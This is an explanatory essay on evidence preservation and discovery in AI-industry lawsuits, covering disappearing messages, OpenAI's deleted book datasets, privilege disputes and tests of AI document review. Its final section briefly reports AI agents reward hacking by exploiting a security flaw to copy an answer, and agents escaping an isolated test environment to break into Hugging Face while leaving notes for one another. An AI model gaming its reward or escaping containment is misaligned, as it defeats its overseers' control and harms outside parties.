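OpenAI's other example comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit in California against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September 2025 the court found that Musk's lawyers had not been open about how they handled his documents, and that something had "likely gone significantly wrong" with the production of his text messages. Either deletion or a lawyer's faulty search could explain the problem with the messages.

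### Denying something for lack of knowledge

Before filing its motion, OpenAI tried to make xAI say whether its executives had used disappearing messages, using requests for admission under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. One side writes a statement of fact, and the other must admit it, specifically deny it, or explain in detail why it can do neither. An admission normally settles the point for the rest of the case.

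On November 6, 2025, OpenAI asked X and xAI to admit that since June 10, 2024 their executives and employees, including Musk, had used such tools for messages relevant to the lawsuit. The companies first refused to answer, calling the question irrelevant. On December 31 they gave a fuller answer but marked it confidential, so OpenAI's lawyers could only paraphrase it. According to the paraphrase, the companies denied the statement because they were not currently aware of any such messages.

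This answer proves little because a search of surviving messages can't find the ones a timer has deleted. A company could truthfully say it had found none even if its executives had sent thousands. OpenAI had asked what people did, and Musk and his colleagues could presumably remember whether they used Signal for work.

Rule 36 partly addresses this problem by letting a party plead lack of knowledge only if it says that it has made a reasonable inquiry and still cannot answer. OpenAI says that xAI described no inquiry, not even asking Musk. It also cites *VeroBlue Farms v. Wulf* (2021), in which a judge in the same Texas district held that a party cannot deny a statement on the ground that it does not know whether the statement is true. Otherwise a party could deny more by inquiring less, which would make the duty to inquire pointless.

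xAI had some reason to be cautious. The statement covered only messages "concerning matters relevant to the claims", and a lawyer may hesitate to confirm the content of messages that no longer exist. But xAI could have admitted that its executives used the applications for business and explained what it could not determine. The former finance chief remembered his own messages well enough to list their subjects.

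OpenAI asked the judge to treat the statements as admitted, which would establish that relevant messages had passed through these tools. OpenAI would still have to prove that the messages were lost, why they were lost, and when xAI's duty to preserve them began.

### What the Texas court has ordered

No ruling on OpenAI's motion appears to have been reported. Later orders in the case addressed the related question of how far OpenAI could search for Musk's business messages outside xAI.

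OpenAI wanted X and xAI to search Musk's email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX, two other companies he runs. A party only has to produce records in its "possession, custody, or control", and X and xAI replied that they did not represent Tesla or SpaceX and did not control the accounts. On May 13, 2026, Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected that argument (*Order*, 2026). He held that Musk controlled his own business accounts, and that an account an executive uses for a company's business is under that company's control. The court in *Musk v. Altman* had made the same finding about Musk's email the previous year.

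District Judge Mark Pittman upheld the order in early June, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Says X Corp. Must Turn Over Tesla, SpaceX Emails* (2026) reported. An xAI finance chief had sent the company's financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address, and Pittman wrote that this "alone is sufficient" to require the search, according to 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails*. OpenAI found this link only because a copy of the emails had survived in xAI's records. If the executive had used Signal with messages set to disappear after a week, OpenAI might never have had the evidence to justify searching the SpaceX account.

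Ray's order also covered Musk's text messages and his XChat account. The plaintiffs told Ray they were still working on those, and he gave them until June 3 to finish. Their answer suggests that at least some XChat messages still existed, so OpenAI's account of near-total deletion may be exaggerated. More than eight months after the lawsuit began, OpenAI was still waiting for messages that could be central to its defence. In February it had complained that the plaintiffs had produced only a handful of corporate policies and no emails.

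The same order shows how hard it is to get a chief executive's files searched without evidence of this kind. X and xAI wanted Apple to search the files of Tim Cook, its chief executive, and Craig Federighi, who ran its software engineering. Ray said the companies had to show that each man probably had relevant evidence that Apple had not already produced. He found that they had shown this for Federighi, but he refused to order a search of Cook's files.

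Elon Musk's companies X and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) settled with Apple in September 2026 but continued to sue OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026). OpenAI asked to see the settlement, but the court found it irrelevant to the remaining claims, Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reported.

### Why OpenAI deleted two collections of books

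In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis (LibGen). OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022. Authors later sued over the training, and in the copyright litigation in New York their lawyers wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted the datasets.

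Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, set out how OpenAI's answer developed:

- **March and April 2024.** OpenAI's lawyers wrote, first to the authors and then to the court, that the company had deleted the datasets "due to" their non-use.
- **January 2025.** Michael Trinh, an OpenAI lawyer testifying for the company, said that its legal department had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's outside lawyer told him not to explain further because the reasons were privileged.
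- **May 2025.** OpenAI said that it would not stop the authors from asking whether non-use was a cause.
- **June 2025.** It withdrew the two 2024 letters and substituted versions that did not mention non-use as a reason.
- **July 2025.** Trinh again refused to explain, and OpenAI's lawyers told the authors that they did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons.

OpenAI (2025) later argued that there had been no change. It said the phrase "due to their non-use" meant that it had already stopped using the datasets when it deleted them. According to OpenAI, non-use prompted it to discuss deletion with its lawyers, and its reasons for going ahead were in those privileged discussions. This is possible, but most people would read the original phrase as giving the reason for the deletion.

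On November 24, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications about the reasons for the deletion and those that mentioned LibGen. Her ruling would have required OpenAI's lawyers to testify about these communications. On February 6, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein set the ruling aside and rejected all three of Wang's grounds for waiver.

The first argument was that OpenAI had revealed one privileged reason for the deletion, non-use, and so could not withhold the rest, because a party may not disclose the helpful part of its legal advice and hide the remainder. Stein answered that the letters had disclosed no legal advice. Saying that a company deleted files it was not using does not reveal what any lawyer said, and a party can't waive privilege by disclosing something that was never privileged.

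Wang had also found that OpenAI made a "moving target" of its privilege claims. Courts sometimes remove privilege to punish a party for changing the basis of its claim to suit its argument. Stein thought OpenAI had been consistent on the point that mattered, because it had always claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers. He called OpenAI's statement about having no non-privileged reasons "inartful", and the instruction that stopped Trinh from answering a question about unprivileged facts "improper", but he did not think these failings were serious enough to justify waiver.

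The remaining ground concerned OpenAI's state of mind. The authors allege that OpenAI infringed their copyrights wilfully, which OpenAI denies. Wang reasoned that denying wilfulness amounts to claiming good faith, and that OpenAI could not do so while withholding its lawyers' advice. Stein held that the denial is not a claim of good faith. The authors have to prove wilfulness, so OpenAI can argue that they have failed to do so without offering evidence about what it believed. It would put the legal advice at issue only if it argued that it had believed its conduct was lawful.

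### The price of keeping the privilege

OpenAI secured that last point by giving up a good-faith defence. Its lawyers told Stein in January 2026 that they would rely instead on arguments such as fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. OpenAI may still present facts to rebut the claim of wilfulness, but it may not have employees testify that they thought their actions were legal.

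Abandoning its claim of good faith could greatly affect the damages OpenAI faces. American copyright law lets a court award as little as $200 per work if the infringer acted innocently, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For a hypothetical 10,000 books, the total would range from $2 million to $1.5 billion. OpenAI can no longer seek the lowest awards, but it can still contest wilfulness, and without proof of that the ordinary maximum is $30,000 per work.

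The concession may have hurt OpenAI less than those figures suggest. A jury would probably have doubted that the company had no reason to suspect a problem with books from a pirate library. OpenAI may also have judged that showing a jury what its lawyers wrote in 2022 would hurt its case more than a good-faith defence would help. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, since innocent companies also protect their lawyers' advice, if only to avoid setting a precedent for the next case.

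The authors had also invoked the crime-fraud exception, which a D.C. judge applied to Meta's research advice in 2025. Wang read a sample of the OpenAI documents privately and refused to apply it, and Stein agreed with her. The lawyers discussed deletion years after the employee had downloaded the books, so their discussions could not have helped with the downloading. Stein also found that the authors had not shown probable cause to believe the discussions helped to conceal it, and noted that OpenAI had since recovered copies of the datasets and handed them over.

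Spoliation law also has little application after the recovery, because evidence that a party can replace is not lost under Rule 37(e). The authors suing OpenAI say the recovered versions are incomplete. They would also have to show that OpenAI expected a lawsuit in mid-2022, about a year before anyone sued it over training on books. The privilege claim does not prove that it did, because attorney-client privilege, unlike work-product protection, does not depend on expecting a lawsuit.

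OpenAI says the authors have learned who downloaded the books, when and how the company deleted the datasets, and which employees and lawyers took part in the decision to delete them. The authors still don't know why the company deleted the datasets, and the privilege may keep the reason secret permanently even though the communications survive.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books could be fair use, but he faulted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for storing pirated copies in a permanent library. Anthropic later settled. Alsup was concerned with where the copies came from and with keeping them for general use, whereas Wang wanted to know why OpenAI had destroyed its copies. The two rulings therefore conflict less than ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, suggested when it compared them and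 concluded that developers are "damned if you do, damned if you don't". A developer that expects a lawsuit could take a dataset out of use and have its outside lawyers keep one copy only as evidence.

### A journal, personal accounts and an unprepared witness

Judge Wang has made several other orders in the New York litigation that limit how a company's records can become unavailable to opposing parties. One arose because OpenAI employees had used direct messages on X for work. *The New York Times*, which is also suing OpenAI and Microsoft, asked for the messages. OpenAI said it did not control them, because a California law forbids employers from requesting access to employees' social media accounts.

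Wang disagreed, according to SDNY Blog. She found that the law stops an employer from demanding passwords and continuing access, but not from collecting particular messages that an employee sent for work. On OpenAI's reading, Californian companies could "permanently hide" business messages by sending them through personal accounts. The Texas judges later reasoned similarly about Musk's email. In both cases, the purpose of the message mattered more than who owned the account. The principle would also cover work messages on an employee's personal Signal account, if the disappearing-message timer had not already deleted them.

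In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the journal of Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder. The journal had come to light in *Musk v. Altman*, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World noted. A private journal can be unusually good evidence of what an executive thought at the time, and companies do not normally delete journals on a schedule or train people in how to write them. But few executives keep one, and lawyers may well now advise them not to.

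The same ruling, which also covered tens of millions of ChatGPT logs, dealt with Vinnie Monaco's testimony on behalf of OpenAI. When an opponent wants testimony from a company as a whole, the company must choose a witness and prepare them to testify to what the company knows, including about events the witness had no part in. Wang found that OpenAI had not prepared Monaco properly, and that the pattern of objections and his resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" a fair examination.

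An unprepared witness can leave an opponent as uninformed as a deleted message would, but a judge can repair the damage more easily by ordering the company to prepare the witness and try again. Before the trouble with Monaco's questioning, Stein had already criticised the instruction that kept another OpenAI witness, Trinh, from answering.

### Apple's accusation against OpenAI

In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, two OpenAI employees who used to work at Apple, and a related hardware company, io Products. Apple alleges that its former engineers stole trade secrets to help OpenAI develop consumer devices. More than 400 former Apple employees have gone to OpenAI, according to *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (Welch, 2026).

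On August 31 Apple said that evidence was being destroyed. One of the defendants, Chang Liu, had kept an Apple laptop after leaving the company, and OpenAI had recently handed it over. Apple's lawyers said the laptop showed that he had "sent instructions for destroying evidence" to an OpenAI colleague and that she had agreed to follow them. They later said that in June 2026 he had told her to have Apple-issued devices "restored", which usually means erased and reset.

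OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It says Liu opened Apple files because former colleagues at Apple had asked for his help, and that Apple had failed to cut off his access. It published messages to support this account in a public reply, *apple is getting this wrong*. The defendants also pointed out that Apple does not say either Liu or his colleague deleted or restored anything.

The case went to Judge Edward Davila, who had ended AllRide's defence in the *WeRide* case over its lost emails and disappearing messages. On October 13 he ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to answer some of Apple's requests within two weeks, well ahead of the normal timetable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that he called Apple's concern about losing logs and other forensic traces "well-taken". He declined to decide whether anyone had deleted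 evidence, and the forensic experts for the two sides disagree about what Liu did.

Davila also accepted some of OpenAI's objections. He refused Apple's request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries in consumer hardware, and said that OpenAI's complaint about Apple rummaging through a competitor's files was "not entirely frivolous". He did order the defendants to hand over, among other things, the copies of devices they had already made and Liu's conversations with the colleague on the messaging app LINE. OpenAI has agreed to copy 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026). Later in October, the court also ordered OpenAI to disclose more about employees' devices and its recruitment practices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*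 (2026).

This intervention came much earlier than in the Google cases, where the plaintiffs learned about the deletion timer after it had been running for months or years. Making an exact copy of a device early in a case preserves its contents even if someone later deletes them from the device. Apple could ask for early intervention because it had the laptop. An outsider without such evidence would have struggled to persuade a judge to act so soon.

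### What commercial opponents have no reason to ask

These disputes all arose from claims about competition, copyright or trade secrets, and none depended on whether an AI model was dangerous. Most of the parties who obtained the orders were large companies, or authors and publishers with a lot of money at stake. They could afford to fight for months over one executive's email or the reason for one deletion.

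Litigants seeking records also had to show that the records were relevant to their own claims. In Texas, X and xAI asked for all Apple's documents about its rules on employees' use of AI. They argued that Apple had publicly praised ChatGPT's safety while restricting its own staff's use of it. Judge Ray told Apple to produce the rules but not the related documents, because he could not see how those were relevant to an antitrust claim. The related documents might have shown what Apple's engineers thought of ChatGPT's risks, but a litigant would need a claim that depended on those risks to obtain them.

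In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a case like this, messages about what managers knew before a release could matter far more than they did in the Google search case.

Even when an opponent obtains the records, the public may not see them. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria refused to let Meta black out large parts of a filing in a lawsuit in which authors claimed the company had trained its AI models on pirated books. He thought Meta mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity. Journalists could read the passages because the authors had obtained the records and the judge rejected Meta's request.

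Regulators can ask about safety before anyone sues, and the FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Companies usually negotiate such demands privately with agency staff, so any gaps in what they hand over may not become public for years. In the Prime case, nearly three years passed between when Amazon certified its privilege logs and when a judge described what it had withheld.

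## What AI can and cannot recover from an incomplete record

Some writers on oversight expect AI to give investigators an advantage even when records are missing. *Rapid fire governance*, an essay on redesigning democratic institutions, proposes automated inspectors for Congress that could scale to match the whole executive branch. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025), which has a commercial interest in such work, describes generative AI as "revolutionizing" the search for evidence, even when people have deleted the messages. Some enforcers were confident of finding evidence without AI. Crowell & Moring's *Short-Term Messages, Long-Term Consequences* quotes Leslie Wulff, who ran the San Francisco office of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, telling lawyers in January 2024: "If the evidence exists, we will find it." She was thinking of copies that co-conspirators or other companies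 might still hold.

Data recovery specialists tend to be less hopeful. JD Supra's *Vanishing Evidence* prioritises preservation over recovery in forensic work on disappearing messages. Exterro's *The Disappearing Evidence Trap* reports a specialist's view that most organisations could not confidently reconstruct a conversation from a channel they had deleted or archived more than a year earlier. Examiners would have to piece it together from mailbox copies, audit logs, backups and individual devices.

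The optimists mostly discuss the capacity to analyze records, and the pessimists mostly discuss access to them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says legislatures often lack both when they try to check how governments use AI. Software can supply the capacity. But even *Rapid fire governance* assumes that its inspectors would have "unfettered access", which they can't have once a timer has deleted the messages. None of these writers estimates how much deletion could be offset by better analysis of the records that survive.

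### Finding relevant documents

In older AI review, lawyers label some documents relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns which words go with each label and ranks the rest. The lawyers read the highest-ranked batch, and the software uses their decisions to rank the remainder again. The lawyers and software repeat this until few relevant documents turn up. With a language model, a lawyer writes down what counts as relevant, and the model labels every document and gives reasons. Robert Keeling, a lawyer who studies these tools, puts their speed at about two documents per second, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*. At that rate, one system could read the roughly 70,000 documents that Amazon released late in the Prime case in about ten hours.

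Researchers judge a review mainly by its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it finds, and its precision, the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Selecting more documents usually raises recall and lowers precision.

Evidence for using software to find relevant legal documents predates language models. From 2006 to 2011, a US standards agency ran the TREC Legal Track, a series of tests in which teams searched large collections for documents relevant to imaginary lawsuits. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack analysed five searches of Enron's emails from the 2009 tests in a 2011 article that helped persuade courts to accept such software. On average, teams using software found 77% of the relevant documents, and 85% of the documents they selected were relevant. People who read everything found 59% of the relevant documents, and 32% of their selections were relevant.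 The software teams' lawyers read only about 2% of the documents.

In June 2026 Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave reported testing a language model against the older method on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant if it showed someone following, breaking or recklessly disregarding American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. To create an answer key, an expert reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

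| Review | Recall | Precision | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, instructed by one lawyer | 87.7% | 28.6% | 18 hours |
| 24 contract lawyers using older ranking software | 64.4% | 39.2% | 1,123 hours |

If the sample was typical, the collection held about 3,300 relevant documents. The language model returned about 10,000 documents, including about 2,900 of the relevant ones. Keeling and a co-author, writing for Conventus Law, stressed that the model saved roughly 98% of the human hours.

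The language model's lead in recall largely disappears when both tools are measured the same way. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, point out that Redgrave compared two different procedures. Contract lawyers could reject any document that the older software ranked highly, and they rejected 34% of those the expert considered relevant, but nobody could reject the language model's choices. If the lawyers' rejections are applied to both tools, recall is 64% for the older software and 59.5% for the language model. If they are applied to neither, recall is 97% and 88%, although the older software reached 97% only by selecting three-quarters of the collection.

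Cormack and Grossman also tested their own method, which learned from the contract lawyers' decisions on 2,000 documents. It matched the language model and took seconds to run on an ordinary computer, after less than an hour of preparation. They are not neutral about a technique they invented, but they used Redgrave's data and published their reasoning. For an agency with few staff, the main benefit of either kind of software is probably that nobody has to read tens of thousands of documents to get a usable result.

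All these percentages depend on an answer key that people disagree about. The expert and the contract lawyers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either marked relevant. In *Gen AI TAR*, the legal-technology analyst Neil Cameron notes that after Redgrave showed the expert the model's reasoning on 151 close calls, he changed ten documents to relevant and six to borderline. No second expert checked these changes, so nobody knows whether he was correcting mistakes or had just been persuaded by the model's reasoning.

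Cameron also points out that the contract lawyers ran the standard quality check, which samples the documents a review has set aside, and it indicated that they had found 100% of the relevant material. The estimate from the random sample of the whole collection was 64%. A company could therefore certify a poor search as adequate in good faith, and its opponent would have no reason to doubt the certification.

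### Judging privilege

Privilege is harder to judge than relevance, and the published tests are much weaker. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested two language models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers. Earlier researchers had marked 1,291 of the sentences as "deliberative", meaning that they revealed advice or opinions from before a decision, which American agencies may withhold from the public. A small model that an agency could run on its own hardware found 46% of these sentences when given a one-line question. When it was told to reason in steps and given examples of difficult sentences, it found 80%, but only 54% of the sentences it flagged were deliberative. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 81% with the one-line question alone, and 55% of the sentences it flagged were deliberative. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these figures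 don't show the limits of AI.

Larooij and Graus prioritized recall because releasing a secret usually does more harm than redacting too much. An investigator would consider excessive redaction the worse error. Attorney-client privilege poses a different problem because it depends on why somebody wrote to a lawyer. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (Gronvall and Keeling, 2019) compared older software with keyword searches at identifying privileged documents, but there seems to be no comparable published test of current language models. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* describes a 2026 exercise by the legal-services firm Percipient in which ten model variants reviewed 78 documents and drafted a privilege log. Nine scored within eight points of one another, but Percipient did not publish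 recall or precision for the privilege decisions.

An investigator testing a company's privilege log has to work without the withheld documents. Software could check whether each entry names a lawyer, whether that lawyer ever replied, who else received the message, and whether the company has produced other parts of the thread. It could then rank the entries by how doubtful they look. The FTC's lawyers did something similar when they noticed lawyers in Amazon's log who never replied, and such a tool would suit claims like the tens of thousands that Amazon later withdrew. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have published a test of such a tool on a real log.

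The closest evidence comes from diplomatic history. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) trained software on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. Using the text and details such as the sender, recipient and subject, the software identified 90% of the classified cables, with a false-positive rate below 11%. Using only the sender and recipient, it identified 95%, but a third of the cables it flagged were unclassified. The researchers read the cables on which the software and the officials disagreed, and found hundreds that were mislabelled. Columbia Journalism Review reported that members of the same research project also used only the metadata of 250,000 withheld cables to work out which topics the department guarded most closely.

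A privilege log is metadata too, so the approach might well transfer. An investigator could use it to choose which entries to challenge, but not to prove a claim false. The investigator also starts with less information than the company, and has to work out which lawyers, law firms and outsiders in the documents are on the company's side, which the company already knows. Lawyers setting up one commercial tool must enter this information first, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026).

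### What agencies and newsrooms have done

Competition agencies have begun to use these tools. *Generative AI Use by Competition Authorities* (May, 2026) reports that Canada's Competition Bureau has a generative AI platform for processing large volumes of data, and that Lithuania's competition council has tried review software on evidence from surprise inspections. In the United States, an Antitrust Division official told MLex that the division uses AI in its investigations, according to EDRM's *DOJ Antitrust Division's Reported AI Use Raises the eDiscovery Bar* (2026). None of these agencies seems to have published recall or precision figures. There also appears to be no public example of a judge using AI to search a party's records.

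May describes another project that did not depend on companies' internal files. Economists used language-processing software to search 300,000 transcripts of companies' calls with investors for signs that competitors were coordinating in public. The work reportedly led to inspections by the European Commission. Companies cannot delete what they have said on these public calls, though they can choose their words.

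Journalists have run the most visible test of AI for searching records. In early 2026 the Justice Department released records of its investigations into Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism* counts roughly 3 million pages and 1.1 million emails. The Times's engineers built a tool that searches by meaning, so it can find a passage about an idea even when the wording is unexpected. They also used AI to tag documents and extract text from images and recordings. Reporters treated the results as tips to verify.

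Kirsten Danis, an investigations editor at the *Times*, told the Reuters Institute that the hard part was "finding the unknowns", because reporters still had to know what to look for. A listener who had searched the files for initials, shortened names and places gave the BBC one of its most important stories, that the former Prince Andrew had apparently shared confidential documents with Epstein. More capable software might have found the email behind that story unprompted, but it could not have found anything in the millions of files that, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In the DOJ's Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal* (2026), the department was still withholding.

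### An example with twenty incriminating messages

In this invented example, a team sends 1,000 messages, 20 of them incriminating. Staff delete 90% of the incriminating messages and half of the rest, so 492 survive, two of them incriminating. The table shows how many incriminating messages an investigator could expect to find.

| Record | 70% recall | 95% recall | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
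| All 1,000 messages | 14 | 19 | 20 |
| The 492 that survive | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2 |

Raising the software's recall from 70% to 95% would add half a message to the number it is expected to find in the surviving record. Keeping every message would add more than twelve, even at 70% recall. Better AI would make little difference to a search of the surviving messages, because even perfect software could find only two.

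Deletion also makes the two surviving incriminating messages harder to pick out. If the better software wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, it flags 68 messages in the full record, 19 of them incriminating. In the surviving record, it flags about 26, with only about two of them incriminating. Good software can reduce this problem. In the Enron searches, at most 1.5% of the emails were relevant, according to Cormack and Grossman, yet the teams using software achieved high precision.

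The surviving messages also misrepresent the full record. An investigator who sees two incriminating messages among the surviving 492, and assumes that the deletions were random, would estimate that the original thousand contained about four, when it actually contained 20.

Investigators have better odds if a single message is enough to open an inquiry or discredit a witness. Software with 70% recall has a 91% chance of finding at least one of the two surviving messages, if it finds or misses each independently. To be safe, the company has to delete almost everything. If each of the 20 messages independently has a 90% chance of deletion, the chance that all of them disappear is only 12%. At 99%, it rises to 82%. A timer that nobody overrides could delete messages that reliably, but people who pick them out by hand will struggle to.

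Optimists could also object that investigators never used to read the whole record. If an agency with the weaker software could search only a random tenth of the full 1,000 messages, it would expect to find 1.4 incriminating ones. An AI-equipped overseer who searched everything left after the deletions would expect to find 1.9. Real investigators choose the likeliest custodians and do better than a random search would, so the overseer's advantage may be smaller or absent. The objection holds only if investigators have missed more evidence because they could not read it than because companies had deleted it. This claim is also an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it.

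### Copies, quotations and silences

The example ignores evidence outside the team's own messages, such as the copies held by other people that Wulff mentions. Those copies could help more than better software. If other companies hold copies of a quarter of the incriminating messages, regardless of which ones the staff deleted, the expected number available rises from 2 to 6.5. Even the weaker software would then find between four and five. AI makes it easier to search several companies' files and match their references to the same meeting or contract, but outsiders rarely receive a company's internal messages.

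Software can also recover parts of a deleted email from the replies that quote it. *Scalable Discovery of Hidden Emails from Large Folders* (Carenini, Ng and Zhou, 2005) describes a program that collects every quoted passage in a mailbox and looks for the original. If there is no original, the program joins overlapping passages from different replies and puts them in order as far as it can. In a test on the inboxes of Enron employees, about half of the employees had an inbox where between 15% and 30% of the emails quoted something missing from that inbox. Some of the originals were in another folder, and others may never have reached that person. The method would recover less from chat, where people seldom quote a whole message in their reply.

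A fact may be recoverable even if most of the messages about it are gone. Roitblat (2021), in *FOMO*, argues that lawyers worry too much about documents their searches miss, because the same facts recur in other documents. In his example, a search finds 100,000 relevant documents and misses 25,000. He calculates at most about a 2.6% chance that the missed documents contain a topic absent from those found. He also sorted 1,676 short messages into 100 topics, and a search that found only 81% of the messages still covered every topic. These results are reassuring when software misses documents haphazardly, but much less so when people delete messages because of their subject, since they may remove every message that mentions it.

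Selective deletion can leave a pattern, however. Software can compare each person's weekly message count with those of colleagues and flag a team that goes quiet when a sensitive topic comes up. *Detecting Time-dependent Structure in Network Data* (2012) describes an algorithm that picked out 36 Enron email addresses whose traffic fell significantly while the company's overall traffic rose from 297 to 423 messages a week. People also send fewer messages because they change jobs, take leave or start meeting in person, so a drop is a reason to ask questions but proves little by itself.

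The State Department cables show what this method can and cannot do. For 128,026 cables that archivists meant to keep, only the metadata survives in the database. Souza and colleagues found that 22% of "Secret" cables had lost their text, compared with 6.5% of less sensitive ones. Most losses date from 1975 and 1976, and several gaps coincide with controversial decisions by Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state. One gap covers the first half of December 1975. A paper copy of a missing cable from that month records a meeting at which President Ford gave Indonesia's president approval to conquer East Timor.

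The National Archives says that some cables disappeared when the department changed computer systems and that somebody deleted others intentionally. Souza and colleagues would not infer a motive from the gaps. Their analysis could show historians which weeks to investigate, but only the paper copy recorded what the two presidents discussed.

Finding a gap in a company's chats requires a log of who wrote to whom and when, and a company may keep such logs only briefly. If a timer deletes everything every day, no week looks quieter than any other. Looking for patterns in timing is better suited to disappearing-message timers that people switch on and off. In the WWE case, Judge Laster compared a few timer changes with the events of a merger, and software could do the same for thousands of changes. Under Rule 37(e), a close match between timer changes and events could help prove intent, but an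 unexplained silence probably would not.

AI could help with witnesses as well, by listing who attended a meeting and where their accounts conflict with other records.

### The same tools in companies' hands

Companies can buy or build the same software as investigators, usually have more money, and start with all the surviving records. May warns that agencies slow to adopt AI could fall further behind the firms they investigate. Because a company reviews its documents first, its tools and instructions also determine which documents reach the investigator's software.

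If AI let a company recheck its privilege claims cheaply and in days, the company would find it harder to call a second review too burdensome, or to blame thousands of mistakes on a rushed team of contract lawyers. If the AI were accurate, the company would also withhold fewer ordinary business emails by accident.

The same tools could also produce more unjustified privilege claims. ComplexDiscovery describes a small test by the software company DecoverAI in which one language model flagged 58 documents, including 26 of the 27 relevant ones. The test covered relevance, but a model that flagged too many documents at a similar rate when judging privilege would fill a log with weak claims. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) warns that when AI agents carry out a review in many steps, each dependent on the one before, an early mistake about one document can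 affect hundreds of later decisions before anyone drafts the privilege log. The paper proposes sending a decision to a lawyer whenever the system's uncertainty passes a set threshold.

AI could also change what employees write. Google's training courses taught staff to avoid certain words, and a writing assistant could give similar advice on every draft. There appears to be no public evidence that a company has used AI this way to keep evidence from investigators, so this is a guess about what the technology makes easy. If such an assistant had stopped employees from writing 15 of the 20 incriminating messages in the example, even a perfect archive would contain only five.

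### How researchers could test the two views

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that nobody seems to have run. They would need several complete company archives that are unfamiliar to the AI models and whose main facts independent experts have already established. Cormack and Grossman caution that publicity about the opioid cases may limit how far Redgrave's results apply to other disputes, and the Enron emails are at least as well known.

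One group would delete messages from copies of the archives, either with a 24-hour timer or by choosing which to delete, with or without AI's help. Separate teams of investigators would then work from a full or a depleted archive, some with AI and some without. Some teams would also receive other companies' copies of the messages. The researchers would score teams on the facts they established rather than the number of messages they recovered, because ten messages about the same fact may reveal little more than one. Some archives should come from companies that had done nothing wrong, because otherwise a team that treated every gap as a sign of guilt would score well.

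The optimists would be right if AI-equipped teams with depleted archives established as many facts as unaided teams with full ones, without accusing more innocent companies. If the AI-equipped teams fell far short when 87% of the messages were missing, as the states suing Google estimate for five of its employees, preservation rules would deserve more attention than better software. As Cameron suggests, any study in which AI explains its conclusions to a human expert should have a second, independent expert check whether each of the first expert's changes of mind was an improvement, and should have the AI challenge the first expert's findings of relevance as well as irrelevance.

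Withheld documents are easier to test for than deleted ones. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (2022) describes a procedure that guarantees the opposing side every relevant document and reveals only as many irrelevant ones as are needed to prove that no relevant document was withheld. It could expose a company that withheld an email it still had, but it does not protect against deletion before the procedure begins.

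## Whether records made by AI systems would survive a request

A model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, usually leaves a step-by-step transcript, whether or not anyone decides to keep a record. Google's advertising staff produced no comparable record. AI developers hold several such records, which are good evidence of what a model did but much poorer evidence of what the company's managers knew about it.

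### What each kind of record could prove

In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a score, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training logs record which tasks, data and scores the developer used, and when. They could prove that a developer had trained a fault into its model, even if it did so by accident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes an agent that exploited a security flaw to read the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward. A log of that attempt would be strong evidence that the scoring had encouraged cheating, but not that anyone at OpenAI had noticed.

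Evaluation results record how a model performed on tests, including safety tests before release. An investigator could compare the date of a failed test with the release date and the company's public statements at the time. But a score means little without the test questions, the settings and the exact version of the model, and a developer may test many versions.

Transcripts of agents' actions are the most detailed of these records. If a customer misuses a model, the customer's instructions can reveal the purpose. If the model misbehaves, the transcript can show that it took harmful steps nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report that traces the agents' actions almost day by day, from notes they left for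 one another in a software store in May to the break-in of July 11 to 13.

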